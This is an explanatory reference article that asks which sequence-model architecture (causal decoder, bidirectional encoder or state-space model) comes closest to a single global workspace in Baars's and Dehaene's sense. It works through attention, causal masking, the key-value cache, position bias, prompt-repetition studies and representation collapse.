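# Causal decoders, bidirectional encoders and state-space models: which comes closest to a single global workspace

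## What a single workspace requires, and how sequence models hold information

Global workspace theory is an account of how a mind shares information among its parts. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in a 1988 book, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux and the neurologist Lionel Naccache later developed a version for the brain. The theory holds that a mind consists of many specialised processes, which run side by side and mostly outside awareness, and one small shared store. Whatever enters the store becomes available to all the processes at once. Supporters of the theory think that being conscious of something is nothing more than its having entered the store.

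A sequence model, such as a large language model, is a program that reads text as an ordered series of pieces and computes a result for each one. Most chatbots run on causal decoders, which compute each result from that piece and the ones before it. Bidirectional encoders use the whole text, both before and after the piece. State-space models such as Mamba carry information from earlier pieces forward in a fixed-size array of numbers. Each design moves information around a text differently, so one can ask which comes closest to having a single shared store of the kind Baars described.

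In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) and a plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues reported that a causal decoder keeps a small set of internal representations that it can report and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. They found the set with the Jacobian lens, a method that uses a model's internal activity to identify the words it is disposed to say now or later. They take no position on subjective experience, and comparing the designs doesn't require one, because the comparison concerns where information is held and what can use it.

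### The theory in outline

Part of the case for specialised processes comes from experiments on language. In experiments described in Baars's *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), people heard a fragment such as "They all rose" and then had to decide quickly whether "flower" or "stood" was a real English word. Because "rose" has to be a verb in that fragment, listeners who used the context at once should have recognised "stood" faster than "flower". Several investigators found that the context made no difference for the first few hundred milliseconds, and only then began to influence the reading. A fast process therefore seems to look up a word's meanings without input from the rest of the sentence.

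Such processes still have to help each other. In Baars's example, "Old men and women are delightful", grammar alone cannot settle whether the women are old too, so a process that handles syntax needs information from one that handles meaning. They exchange that information through the workspace. In a passage reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), he compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and to a television station. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) call it a common "communication protocol", through which systems that are not directly connected can access each other's contents. They list five kinds of system that must take part in humans: perception, motor control, long-term memory, evaluation, and the direction of attention. Other systems probably never take part. If the brainstem circuits that regulate blood pressure have no link to the workspace, we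 cannot become aware of their activity through introspection.

The workspace has limited capacity, and contents compete for it. When the two eyes receive incompatible pictures, one picture drives the other out of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache also review experiments by Mack and Rock in which many people engaged in a demanding visual task failed to notice something unexpected. In some conditions, people missed even a large black circle shown at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds. Words missed in this way still influenced how people later completed word stems, so the brain had processed the words without their entering the workspace. In slides for a lecture course at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) puts the limit at a single coalition of processors feeding the workspace at any given moment.

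In Dehaene and Naccache's version, information enters the workspace abruptly. They illustrate this with a small simulated network, a chain of processors in which one processor also forms a loop with a distant workspace. A short burst of input travels the whole chain but barely activates the workspace. A slightly longer burst triggers self-sustaining activity in the loop, involving the workspace and processors together. This sudden, all-or-none entry is called ignition. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) estimate that it occurs about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus in humans. They add that a stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness can produce the full response on one trial and almost none on the next.

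Information that has entered the workspace can also last. In certain visual illusions, two objects of equal length look unequal, but people who reach for one immediately open their fingers to nearly the right width. If they have to wait after the object disappears, their grip becomes less accurate and starts to follow the illusion. Dehaene and Naccache infer that the motor system had an accurate but unconscious measurement that could not survive the delay, whereas the inaccurate conscious one could.

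A global workspace does not have to be a separate organ. Dehaene and Naccache reject the idea of a central place where the brain displays information to an inner audience. When a circuit joins the workspace, its information becomes available in the original format, without a copy, and the set of participating circuits changes from moment to moment. A store spread over many components of a computer program could therefore still qualify as a workspace, provided that the components act together as one.

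### Four conditions, and three claims of different strength

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned the theory into a checklist for machines. Patrick Butlin and Robert Long restated it in 2026 with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, in an essay of their own for the external commentary on Anthropic's results. Their conditions are these:

- Modules: the system has several specialised subsystems that do sophisticated work in parallel.
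- Bottleneck: the subsystems connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so some mechanism has to select what gets in.
- Global broadcast: information in the workspace goes to all the modules.
- Selection: what enters next depends on the workspace's current state, and the workspace can thereby steer the modules through a complex task.

The 2023 report uses "module" loosely, so a subsystem can count as one even if it acquired its function through training and other subsystems can influence it. "Limited" means that the workspace has less capacity than the modules that feed it have collectively. A one-way pipeline with several input modules, a narrow middle and several outputs would meet the module and bottleneck requirements. It would fail the broadcast requirement, because information must reach all modules, including the input modules. Whether that return flow has to be recurrent in a strict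 sense is disputed. Butlin and colleagues illustrate selection with the planning of a dinner party, in which one looks in the fridge, recalls earlier evenings, imagines how the food will taste and how the guests will get on, and decides what to do next based on the goal and the conclusions so far. They leave open how to treat a system with several workspaces, each serving an overlapping group of modules.

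In the 2026 essay, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long also separate three claims. The weakest is that a system has a privileged set of representations, which are available for report and flexible reasoning while the rest are not. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream. This requires something to hold them together, such as competition for entry that all the current contents influence, or shared mechanisms that carry the effects of every member of the stream to the rest of the system. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the theory's full sense, meaning that it integrates several modules and sends the same information to each.

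Their deliberately artificial example shows how a set of accessible representations can fail to form a single stream. In it, some representations are accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing. The two groups hardly affect each other and act on reasoning in somewhat different ways. A researcher who tested the representations one at a time would find each of them accessible, and could easily conclude that the system had one workspace when it had two unconnected facilities. The word "single" in the question about architectures excludes this case.

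Not everyone accepts the checklist, and *A Case for AI Consciousness*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, compares it with two rivals. VanRullen and Kanai require selected content to go immediately to all the other modules. Juliani and colleagues require a central module that can maintain information over time and manipulate it. Neither account limits capacity, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think a limit is inessential. They argue that if a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, nobody would conclude that the person had stopped being conscious. Similarly, they argue that a conscious system would not stop being conscious if it acquired an extra module that could send to the workspace but not receive from it, so broadcast to every module is inessential too. These intuitions are about consciousness, and they have less force against a functional question. A store that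 held everything might leave the system conscious, but it would no longer choose what the rest of the system should attend to.

### Five questions for any design

The published conditions do not transfer directly to sequence models. The first problem is modules. Gurnee and colleagues observe that transformer-based models have no obviously separable input processors. The five questions below are this reference's own arrangement, based on the conditions above, and apply equally to all the designs.

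- Reach: does a content get to every part of the system?
- Carrier: does one thing hold the contents, or do many?
- Capacity: is the store small compared with everything the system computes?
- Selection: does what gets in depend on what the store already holds?
- Continuity: does the same store persist over time, along with what is in it?

Reach means the same as global broadcast, except that information is broadcast to parts rather than modules. In a sequence model, the parts are the positions in the text and the successive layers of computation at each position. A piece of information may reach every position but few layers, or the reverse. Capacity and selection carry over from the checklist almost unchanged.

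The carrier question comes from the distinction between a set and a stream, and from the unsolved case of several workspaces. It also draws on Baars, who wrote that "only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment" (quoted in *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates*). A system with many carriers could still have a single workspace, given what Dehaene and Naccache concede about the brain's shifting coalitions, but the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the carriers work as one.

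The continuity requirement is based on the delayed-grasping experiments and on the maintenance requirement in Juliani and colleagues' list. Continuity over time could mean two things in a language model, which steps through its layers and also from word to word. A store might last through one kind of step and not the other.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position in the sequence, the model maintains a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. At first the vector encodes little more than the token's identity. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads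 from and writes to. A language model can use the stream's final value to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

Each position has its own residual stream, which all the layers share, so a text of a thousand tokens has a thousand streams. Moving information from one position to another requires a further operation, and the designs differ in which operation they use.

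### Attention, the causal mask and the recurrent state

In a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, the operation is attention. A layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and obtains three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. Stacking these for all positions gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

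where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of positions, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Division by √d stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each position then receives the sum of all the values, multiplied by its weights. A layer does this several times in parallel, with different matrices, and each such unit is an attention head.

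In an invented example, the sentence is "The old man the boats", with one token per word, and the query at "man" scores 0 against "The", 2 against "old", 1 against "man", 0 against the second "the" and 3 against "boats". The softmax gives "boats" a weight of 0.62, "old" 0.23, "man" 0.08 and each article 0.03. The new information at "man" comes mostly from "boats", but all five words contribute. Butlin and colleagues point out that attention of this kind is a graded weighting, with no all-or-none step like ignition, so the shared word "attention" is no evidence that a transformer selects contents as a workspace does.

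A causal decoder adds a causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Before the softmax, the model replaces the score for every later position with minus infinity. Those positions then get zero weight, because e to the power of minus infinity is zero. With the same invented scores, "man" now gives 0.67 of its weight to "old", 0.24 to itself, 0.09 to "The" and none to "boats". The mask lets the model learn to predict every next word of a text in one parallel computation, because no position receives information from the word being predicted there.

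Each state-space layer keeps a recurrent state, an array of numbers that it passes from one token to the next, instead of computing pairwise scores. At token t the layer combines the old state h₍t−1₎ with the current input xₜ to make a new state hₜ, and computes its output at that position from hₜ. The state stays the same size however long the text is. The layer cannot go back to the vector at an earlier position, so it cannot recover anything the updates have not preserved. The model still has a residual stream at each position, which its layers read and add to as in a transformer.

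### Who can read whom

"The old man the boats" is awkward to read because most people take "the old man" as a phrase, then reach "the boats" without having found a verb. The sentence makes sense only if "the old" means old people and "man" means to crew. Readers have no evidence that "man" is a verb until the fourth and fifth words.

In the grid below, each row is a position that reads, and the five marks in a cell stand for the five words in order. A ● means the position can read the word's vector directly, a ○ means information about the word can reach it only as part of a recurrent state, and a · means no information about the word can reach it.

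| Reading position | Causal decoder | Bidirectional encoder | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ● · · · · | ● ● ● ● ● | ● · · · · |
| old | ● ● · · · | ● ● ● ● ● | ○ ● · · · |
| man | ● ● ● · · | ● ● ● ● ● | ○ ○ ● · · |
| the | ● ● ● ● · | ● ● ● ● ● | ○ ○ ○ ● · |
| boats | ● ● ● ● ● | ● ● ● ● ● | ○ ○ ○ ○ ● |

A diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes, usually has the encoder's pattern on every pass.

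The grid describes one layer, but adding layers does not open its closed cells. In a causal decoder, the first vector at "man" depends only on the word "man". Each layer then adds information from positions one to three, whose vectors depend only on those same three words or fewer. By induction, no layer can add information about "boats" to the vector at "man". The same argument applies to the state-space model. Both models can represent the right reading of the sentence at "boats", where all the words are available, but unlike an encoder, neither can go back and correct the vector at "man".

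A cut is an imagined line between two neighbouring positions, used to count how much information can cross it. A cut between "man" and the second "the" leaves three words on the left and two on the right. In the encoder's grid, each of the two later positions reads the three earlier ones, so six direct readings cross from left to right, and six more cross from right to left. The causal decoder has only the six from left to right. In the decoder, the keys and values of the earlier positions cross the cut at every layer, and their amount grows with each word to the left of it. The state-space model also has six paths from left to right, but they all go through one fixed-size recurrent state per layer. When a model generates text from left to right, the word it has just generated also crosses the cut as the next input.

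## Causal decoders: each position reads only what came before

Each layer of a causal decoder updates the vector at every position in two steps. At "man" in "The old man the boats", attention takes the previous layer's vectors for "The", "old" and "man" and adds a weighted mix of their information to the residual stream at "man". A feed-forward network then uses the vector at "man" alone to compute a result, which the layer also adds to the stream.

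Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, write the routine as two equations. For position i, leaving out the learned matrices and the layer numbers, they are

zᵢ = vᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ norm(vⱼ), summed over all j ≤ i

new vᵢ = zᵢ + ψ(norm(zᵢ))

Here each v is a vector from the layer below, αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and ψ is the feed-forward network. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. Some decoders, including the open models in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), instead run attention and the feed-forward network side by side in each layer, so that both start from the same vector, but the mask works the same way.

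### Nested views

The vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t and the model's fixed weights, however many layers the model has. Each position can therefore draw on one more token than the position before it. In a text that begins "The old man", the first position has "The", the second has "The old", and the third has "The old man". Only the last position can draw on the whole text. In a text of a thousand tokens, the average position can draw on about half.

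The vector at "man" is the same whether the sentence continues with "the boats" or "sat down", and every later position that attends to "man" uses that same vector. Training could teach a model to leave both interpretations open in that vector, but the vector cannot reflect which one the later words support.

### The key-value cache

Later words cannot change earlier vectors, so a decoder that generates text can compute each position once and keep the results. It stores the keys and values of every position so far, at every layer, in the key-value cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calls the cache "write-once per token and read-forever". Companies that run language models also reuse it between requests. If two prompts open with the same instructions, the second can start from the keys and values stored for the first. Singh classes this reuse as lossless, which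 is possible only because the rest of a prompt does not affect the vectors of its opening.

The cache holds 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head for each token, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, split across 32 heads of 80 each, so it stores 2 × 32 × 32 × 80 = 163,840 numbers per token. This means 491,520 numbers can cross a cut between "man" and the second "the", and about 164 million can cross a cut after a thousand tokens. Llama-3-70B is far larger but stores the same amount per token, because each of its 80 layers has only eight key-value heads, which 64 query heads share. The hybrid model Qwen3.6-27B stores 32,768 numbers per token, according to *Minima-KV* (2026), because only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. In all three models, the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

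These counts overstate how much information passes to later positions. Each layer computes a position's key and value from the same 2,560 numbers, so at most half of the 163,840 are independent. The cache is also a fixed function of the tokens, so it contains no information about the text that the tokens lack. But it stores the results of earlier computation, which later positions can use without repeating it.

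As a workspace, the cache makes each entry available to all later positions, but it has no bottleneck. Every position writes to it at every layer, and no entry displaces another. Selection happens only when a position reads the cache, and attention then gives some positions large weights and others almost none.

### The limit in depth

The mask limits which positions can use a piece of content, and the order of the layers limits which layers can use it. Each layer reads the vectors that the layer below produced at other positions. Suppose that at "boats", layer 20 of a 32-layer decoder identifies "man" as a verb. At the next position, layers 21 to 32 can read this result, but layers 1 to 20 must process the new word without it.

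No other position can read what layer 32 adds, because it is the last layer. Its output vector is used only to pick the next token, which becomes the input to the first layer at the next position. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers, a ratio of about 2,700 to 1. The larger figure is the vector's storage capacity, not the amount of information a model puts in it, so the real gap is probably smaller.

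When an ordinary decoder writes a token, only the chosen word carries forward from the last layer's output, but the keys and values from the layers below stay in the cache. If those layers represented several possible next steps, later positions can still read them. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in language models, therefore overstates the loss when it describes everything beyond the chosen word as discarded. A method called Coconut feeds the final vector back as the next input in place of a word, so that even final-layer content can reach layer 1.

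The token has one advantage over the cache in that every layer at the next position can use it. A decoder that writes out its reasoning gets this benefit with each word, which carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The depth limit may also matter less for workspace-like content than for other kinds. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, such content appears after an initial band of layers and is replaced in the last few by content about the next word. Much of it should therefore form low enough in the stack for later positions to read it in their upper layers.

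### What the missing backward path costs

If later words cannot revise earlier vectors, the order of a prompt should matter even when it doesn't change the meaning. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested this on 21 decoders with multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.26% correct when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.54% when it came after them, hardly better than with no passage at all. They could still repeat the options back about 95% of the time, so they had not forgotten them. Five worked examples in the unfamiliar order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Flan-T5, which processes its prompt with a bidirectional encoder, lost just 2.30 points when the passage came last.

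When the options came before the passage, Ok and Lee replaced the options' vectors with those from the passage-first order, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. When the passage came first, they blocked attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.46%. That is well below the score for the options-first order, so the block probably disrupted the models in other ways too, and the drop overstates the effect of the causal mask.

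The final position could read both the passage and the options in either order. When the options came first, however, their vectors were computed without the passage, and the final position mostly failed to make up for that. Ok and Lee point out that the architecture doesn't make this failure inevitable. In principle, a model could do the whole comparison at the final position.

A simple remedy is to give the model the text twice, so that every word in the second copy can read the whole first copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) tested this on embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences and that search engines compare for similarity. Embeddings are often made by averaging the vectors at all positions. Two sentences that both begin "She loves summer" then look too similar, because the vectors for the opening words are identical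 whatever follows. Springer and colleagues built sentences with identical openings and averaged only the vectors for the opening words in the second copy. The average was typically closer to a query sentence's embedding when the two sentences' endings agreed than when they did not. Since the openings were identical, the difference had to come from the later words, which the second copy's opening could read in the first copy.

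On a standard set of embedding tasks, repeating the input raised the average score of the decoder Mistral-7B from 45.88 to 55.07 without further training. Once the model had been trained for embedding, repetition raised the score only from 63.98 to 64.68. Training the model in the same way without the causal mask gave 64.23, so it seems a decoder can learn to work around most of the handicap the mask imposes.

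Springer and colleagues also tested the last position's vector by itself, before any such training. It scored only 32.52, although it is the only vector computed from the whole sentence. When the prompt asked for a one-word summary, the last position's vector scored 54.96. A decoder's last position evidently collects the information needed to predict the next word, and that information is often not a summary of the text.

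Repetition also helps with ordinary questions. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repeated prompts on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were told not to reason step by step. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never fell significantly. The most striking case was a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% right with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. With one copy, the model has processed every name before it reaches the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version did not improve accuracy.

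When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt won five comparisons, lost one and tied 22. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because written reasoning often starts by restating part of the prompt. Ok and Lee found that reasoning halved the penalty for putting the options before the passage, and for Gemini 3 Flash cut it from 11.84 points to 1.97. Repeating just the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points originally lost.

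*Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question neither improves nor harms performance on three question-answering datasets. This may be because, when the question already follows the passage, a second copy has access to no more of the passage than the first.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from seeing the text again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, repeated both the image and the question for 12 models that answer questions about pictures, which raised every model's average score, by up to 1.7 points. But for some models, placing a blank image between two copies of the question improved reasoning more than repeating the question alone. In a further test, the model could read only the added block and a short cue when choosing its answer. Even blocks without any relevant content raised accuracy, by up to 40.9 points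 over the cue alone, because their positions had collected information from the real image and the question. Extra positions can therefore help by giving a decoder more places to compute. The effect depends on the model and the filler. The Qwen2.5-VL models, for example, benefited from images of random noise but barely from uniform images.

### Unequal influence on the last position

The last position can read every word, but some words affect it more than others because of where they stand. Barbero and colleagues analysed this by tracing the routes information can take. At each layer, content from a word can stay at its position or move to a later one. In a three-layer decoder, 15 such routes lead from "The" to the final vector at "boats", compared with 10 from "old", 6 from "man", 3 from the second "the" and 1 from "boats" itself. Their upper limit on how strongly a word can affect the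 final vector adds up all its routes, weighted by attention, so early words have more chances to affect it.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, repeating the last token of a long enough text changes the final vector by less than a computer's rounding error. In a related test, they gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones that ended in a zero and asked for the last digit. When the row reached about 300 digits, the model was answering "one". It did better when the zero came first.

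In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the route-counting idea into a general theorem. They treated the mask as a network of one-way links and multiplied the attention weights of successive layers to find each token's share in every later vector. Without a residual stream, the first token's share approaches 100% at every position as layers are added, and all other shares shrink exponentially. This happens because every other position can read the first token, both directly and through the positions in between. Many models also encode position in a way that favours nearby words, which works against this effect. In small networks that Wu and colleagues trained on data with no preferred position, adding layers still strengthened the bias towards the beginning.

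Real decoders have a residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. The table shows the stream's effect in an invented two-layer decoder that attends equally to every word it can read. Each row gives the words' shares in the final vector at "boats".

| | The | old | man | the | boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Half attention, half residual stream | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

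With the residual stream, the last word has the largest share and the first word comes second. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They measured how strongly each layer mixes in attention, used that to predict each position's influence, and compared the predictions with the influence they observed. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mix. Influence was often highest at both ends of the text and lowest in between. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows mathematically that the middle has weak influence, while the residual stream preserves the last token's influence.

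These are averages over many texts, and attention can still pick out a relevant word in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how far the pattern explains failures to retrieve facts from the middle of a text. The pattern still counts somewhat against a decoder's last position as a workspace, because in global workspace theory what enters the workspace depends on the competing contents and the current goal, whereas in a decoder some words get part of their advantage from position alone.

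### Many workspaces or one that moves

We could describe a decoder as having either one workspace per position, each confined to its own prefix, or a single workspace that moves along the text with the newest position.

The case for many workspaces starts with the separate residual streams at each position. When a decoder processes a prompt, it computes all the positions in parallel, layer by layer, so no position is the current one. The vectors at "man" and "boats" can encode incompatible interpretations of the same word, and no mechanism brings them into agreement. That fits badly with Baars's requirement of one consistent content at a time. The experiments on prompt order also support this case. When the options came before the passage, their vectors contained no information from it, and the final position did not make up for that.

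The case for a single moving workspace is stronger when the decoder is generating text. The model then computes only the newest position, which can read the stored results of all earlier positions and so has access to everything they could read. The positions also share a format, at least approximately. The Jacobian lens yields readable words even though it uses the same matrix for every position in a layer, averaged over effects on the same position and on later ones.

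If a decoder's positions are treated as moments in time, the lack of a backward path is not a defect. A person reading "The old man the boats" who realises at "boats" that "man" is a verb can change their present interpretation, but not what they thought a second earlier. A decoder likewise can't change its earlier positions, and repeating the prompt or having it write out its reasoning would amount to letting it think again.

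The difficulty for this view is that a person's workspace can hold a content from one moment to the next, while a decoder starts each new position from little more than the latest token and has to retrieve everything else from the cache, layer by layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* documents broadcast within a single forward pass, which does not by itself show that a content persists from one generated word to the next.

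The timing of the computation also cannot show whether a decoder has a single workspace. Apart from rounding, a decoder produces the same vectors whether it generates a text word by word or processes the finished text in parallel. If one workspace moves along the text during generation, it must also exist during parallel processing, when no position is the newest. A defender of the single workspace therefore has to show that the positions function as one workspace, for instance that changing something represented at one position changes what the following positions represent and do.

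## Bidirectional encoders: every position reads every other

An encoder layer runs the same two steps as a decoder layer, attention and then a feed-forward network, but without the causal mask. The sum in the equation for position i therefore runs over every j, not only j ≤ i. With the invented scores used earlier for "The old man the boats", "boats" now gets 0.62 of the attention weight at "man" instead of zero, so the vector there can represent "man" as a verb.

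After one such layer, every position can carry information from the whole text, but only about separate words, because the first layer reads vectors that encode little more than each word's identity. The second layer reads the updated vectors. Suppose the first layer uses "the boats" to mark "man" as a verb. In that layer, "old" could read only the original vector for "man", so its own vector may still represent an adjective. In the second layer, "old" can read the updated vector for "man", and its own vector can change to represent a noun. Because all positions update at the same time, a correction at one word needs at least one more layer to reach the others.

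Ok and Lee found that Flan-T5, which has a bidirectional encoder, lost little accuracy when the passage came last. This fits the encoder's ability to revise its vectors for early words using later ones. However, adding one word to the end of a text can change every vector before it, so the encoder has to compute them all again, whereas a decoder can reuse its cache.

In encoders, as in decoders, a result computed in a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model makes another pass, as diffusion language models do.

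### Full reach, many carriers

At every layer, an encoder has one vector for each token, and each vector can draw on the whole text. Training gives the vectors different tasks, though. BERT, the 2018 Google model that set the pattern for text encoders, was trained to predict hidden words. If "man" and "boats" are hidden in "The old man the boats", the third position has to represent what fits between "old" and "the", and the fifth has to represent what could follow "the". Training rewards each position only for its own prediction, and no capacity limit forces the positions to hold the same content.

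BERT also places an extra marker, the class token, at the front of the text, and training turns its final vector into a summary that a classifier can use. Although this summary makes the class token look like a candidate for the workspace, information does not have to pass through it. The class token can read every word, and every word can read it, but "man" and "boats" can also read each other directly. Cutting all the links except those to and from the class token would create a real bottleneck, because everything the words exchanged would have to pass through one vector.

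The positions might still work as one store if their contents came to agree. Mathematical work on this question shows that attention makes them agree in a simplified network.

### What repeated averaging does

The simplified network has attention but no residual stream and no feed-forward networks. If we also leave out the value matrices, each layer computes

new X = A X

where the rows of X are the vectors and the rows of A are the attention weights. The weights in a row are positive and add up to one, so every new vector is an average of old ones. An average always lies within the range of the things averaged, and repeated averaging draws the vectors together.

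In the invented example below, three positions each hold a single number. Under full attention, each position gives half its weight to itself and a quarter to each of the others. Under the causal mask, later positions get no weight, and the remaining weights scale up to add to one. The first position then gives all its weight to itself, and the second gives a third to the first and two thirds to itself.

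| | Full attention | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 3, 0 |
| After 1 layer | 5.25, 3.75, 3.00 | 9, 5.00, 3.00 |
| After 2 layers | 4.31, 3.94, 3.75 | 9, 6.33, 5.00 |
| After 3 layers | 4.08, 3.98, 3.94 | 9, 7.22, 6.33 |
| After 10 layers | 4.00, 4.00, 4.00 | 9, 8.90, 8.84 |

With full attention, all three positions approach 4, the average of the starting numbers. The starting numbers count equally in this average only because these weights are symmetrical. With the mask, the first position never changes because it reads only itself, and the other two move towards its value.

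Real attention weights depend on the vectors, which speeds up the process. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a bound for full attention. They measured the spread of the vectors, meaning how far they are from all being the same, and showed that after L layers

spread ≤ (4βH/√d)^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) × (starting spread)^(3ᴸ)

where H is the number of heads, d is the length of a query, and β is a limit on the size of the weight matrices. Apart from the constant, each layer cubes the spread. A spread of 0.5 would fall to 0.125, then to 0.002, then to less than a hundred-millionth. The cube arises because similar vectors produce similar attention weights. The weights at two positions come to differ by roughly the square of the spread, and they multiply vectors that themselves differ by the spread. The bound guarantees convergence only if the constant and the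 starting spread are small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw it happen well outside that range.

Their proof needs every position to read every other. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any mask under which at least one token can reach all the positions, directly or through others. Only the first token can do so under a causal mask, while every token can under full attention. The paper's bound on the spread after t layers is a constant times (1 − εʳ)^(t/r), where ε is the smallest attention weight between linked positions and r is the number of steps from the best-placed token to the farthest position. For both full and causal attention, r is 1. If each position reads only its neighbours, r is larger and the guaranteed convergence is slower.

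The two columns of the table are the ends of a range. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a decoder's first token comes to dominate in the attention-only case. They also analysed a prefix mask, which lets every position read the first K tokens. All positions then converge to a mixture of those K tokens, each of which keeps a share that does not vanish. A decoder has K = 1, and an encoder has K equal to the length of the text.

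These results leave out the residual stream, but adding one does not by itself prevent convergence. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) treated depth as continuous time, so that each layer moves a vector slightly and normalisation keeps it on a sphere. They proved that if the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, the vectors at all positions converge to the first token's starting vector, for any query and key matrices and almost any starting point. They conjectured that with many other value matrices, the vectors converge to two opposite points instead. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) proved part of this conjecture, for symmetric value matrices.

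Reaching the end state, where all positions share the same content, may take far more layers than any model has. In one simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 positions gathered into seven clusters by time 150 and had barely moved by time 500. Earlier work had found similar long-lived clusters under full attention. At realistic depths, this kind of attention seems to produce several groups of similar positions rather than one.

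### Why real encoders keep their positions apart

Dong and colleagues tested three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The vectors within each model quickly became almost the same when the researchers removed the residual connections, which create the residual stream, but not when they left the connections in place.

The example with 9, 3 and 0 shows part of the reason. If the first layer adds its averages to the old numbers, the result is 14.25, 6.75 and 3. The gap between the highest and lowest grows from 9 to 11.25, but the average doubles from 4 to 8, so the positions are still closer in relative terms. The residual stream has slowed the convergence, but whether it stops depends on what attention adds. Trained value matrices can make the addition small or point it in a direction that preserves the existing differences, and Dong and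 colleagues show that there are infinitely many settings in which the differences survive any number of layers. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), the strength of the residual connections and the scale of the initial weights determine whether a network starts out collapsed. For decoders, Herasimchyk and colleagues likewise describe two possible outcomes instead of inevitable collapse, depending on how much attention mixes in across all layers.

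Feed-forward networks help in another way. Each applies the same function at every position, and that function can stretch a small difference into a large one. After two layers of averaging, the numbers 4.31, 3.94 and 3.75 are close together, but a function that rises steeply between 3.75 and 3.94 would separate them again. It could not separate two positions that had become exactly equal. In the trained models without residual connections, the feed-forward networks did not seem to slow the collapse, though Dong and colleagues warn that the inputs to those networks were unlike any in their training.

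Researchers disagree about whether layer normalisation, the rescaling step, also helps prevent collapse. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no part, and *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) also concludes that it neither prevents collapse nor speeds it up. But Wu and colleagues (2024) constructed value matrices with which normalised attention keeps the vectors from all becoming multiples of one another, even without a residual stream. This construction does not establish whether trained models do the same.

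Trained transformers show some convergence. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that in both GPT-2, which is a decoder, and an image encoder, the vectors at many positions come to point in exactly the same direction, while others stay distinct.

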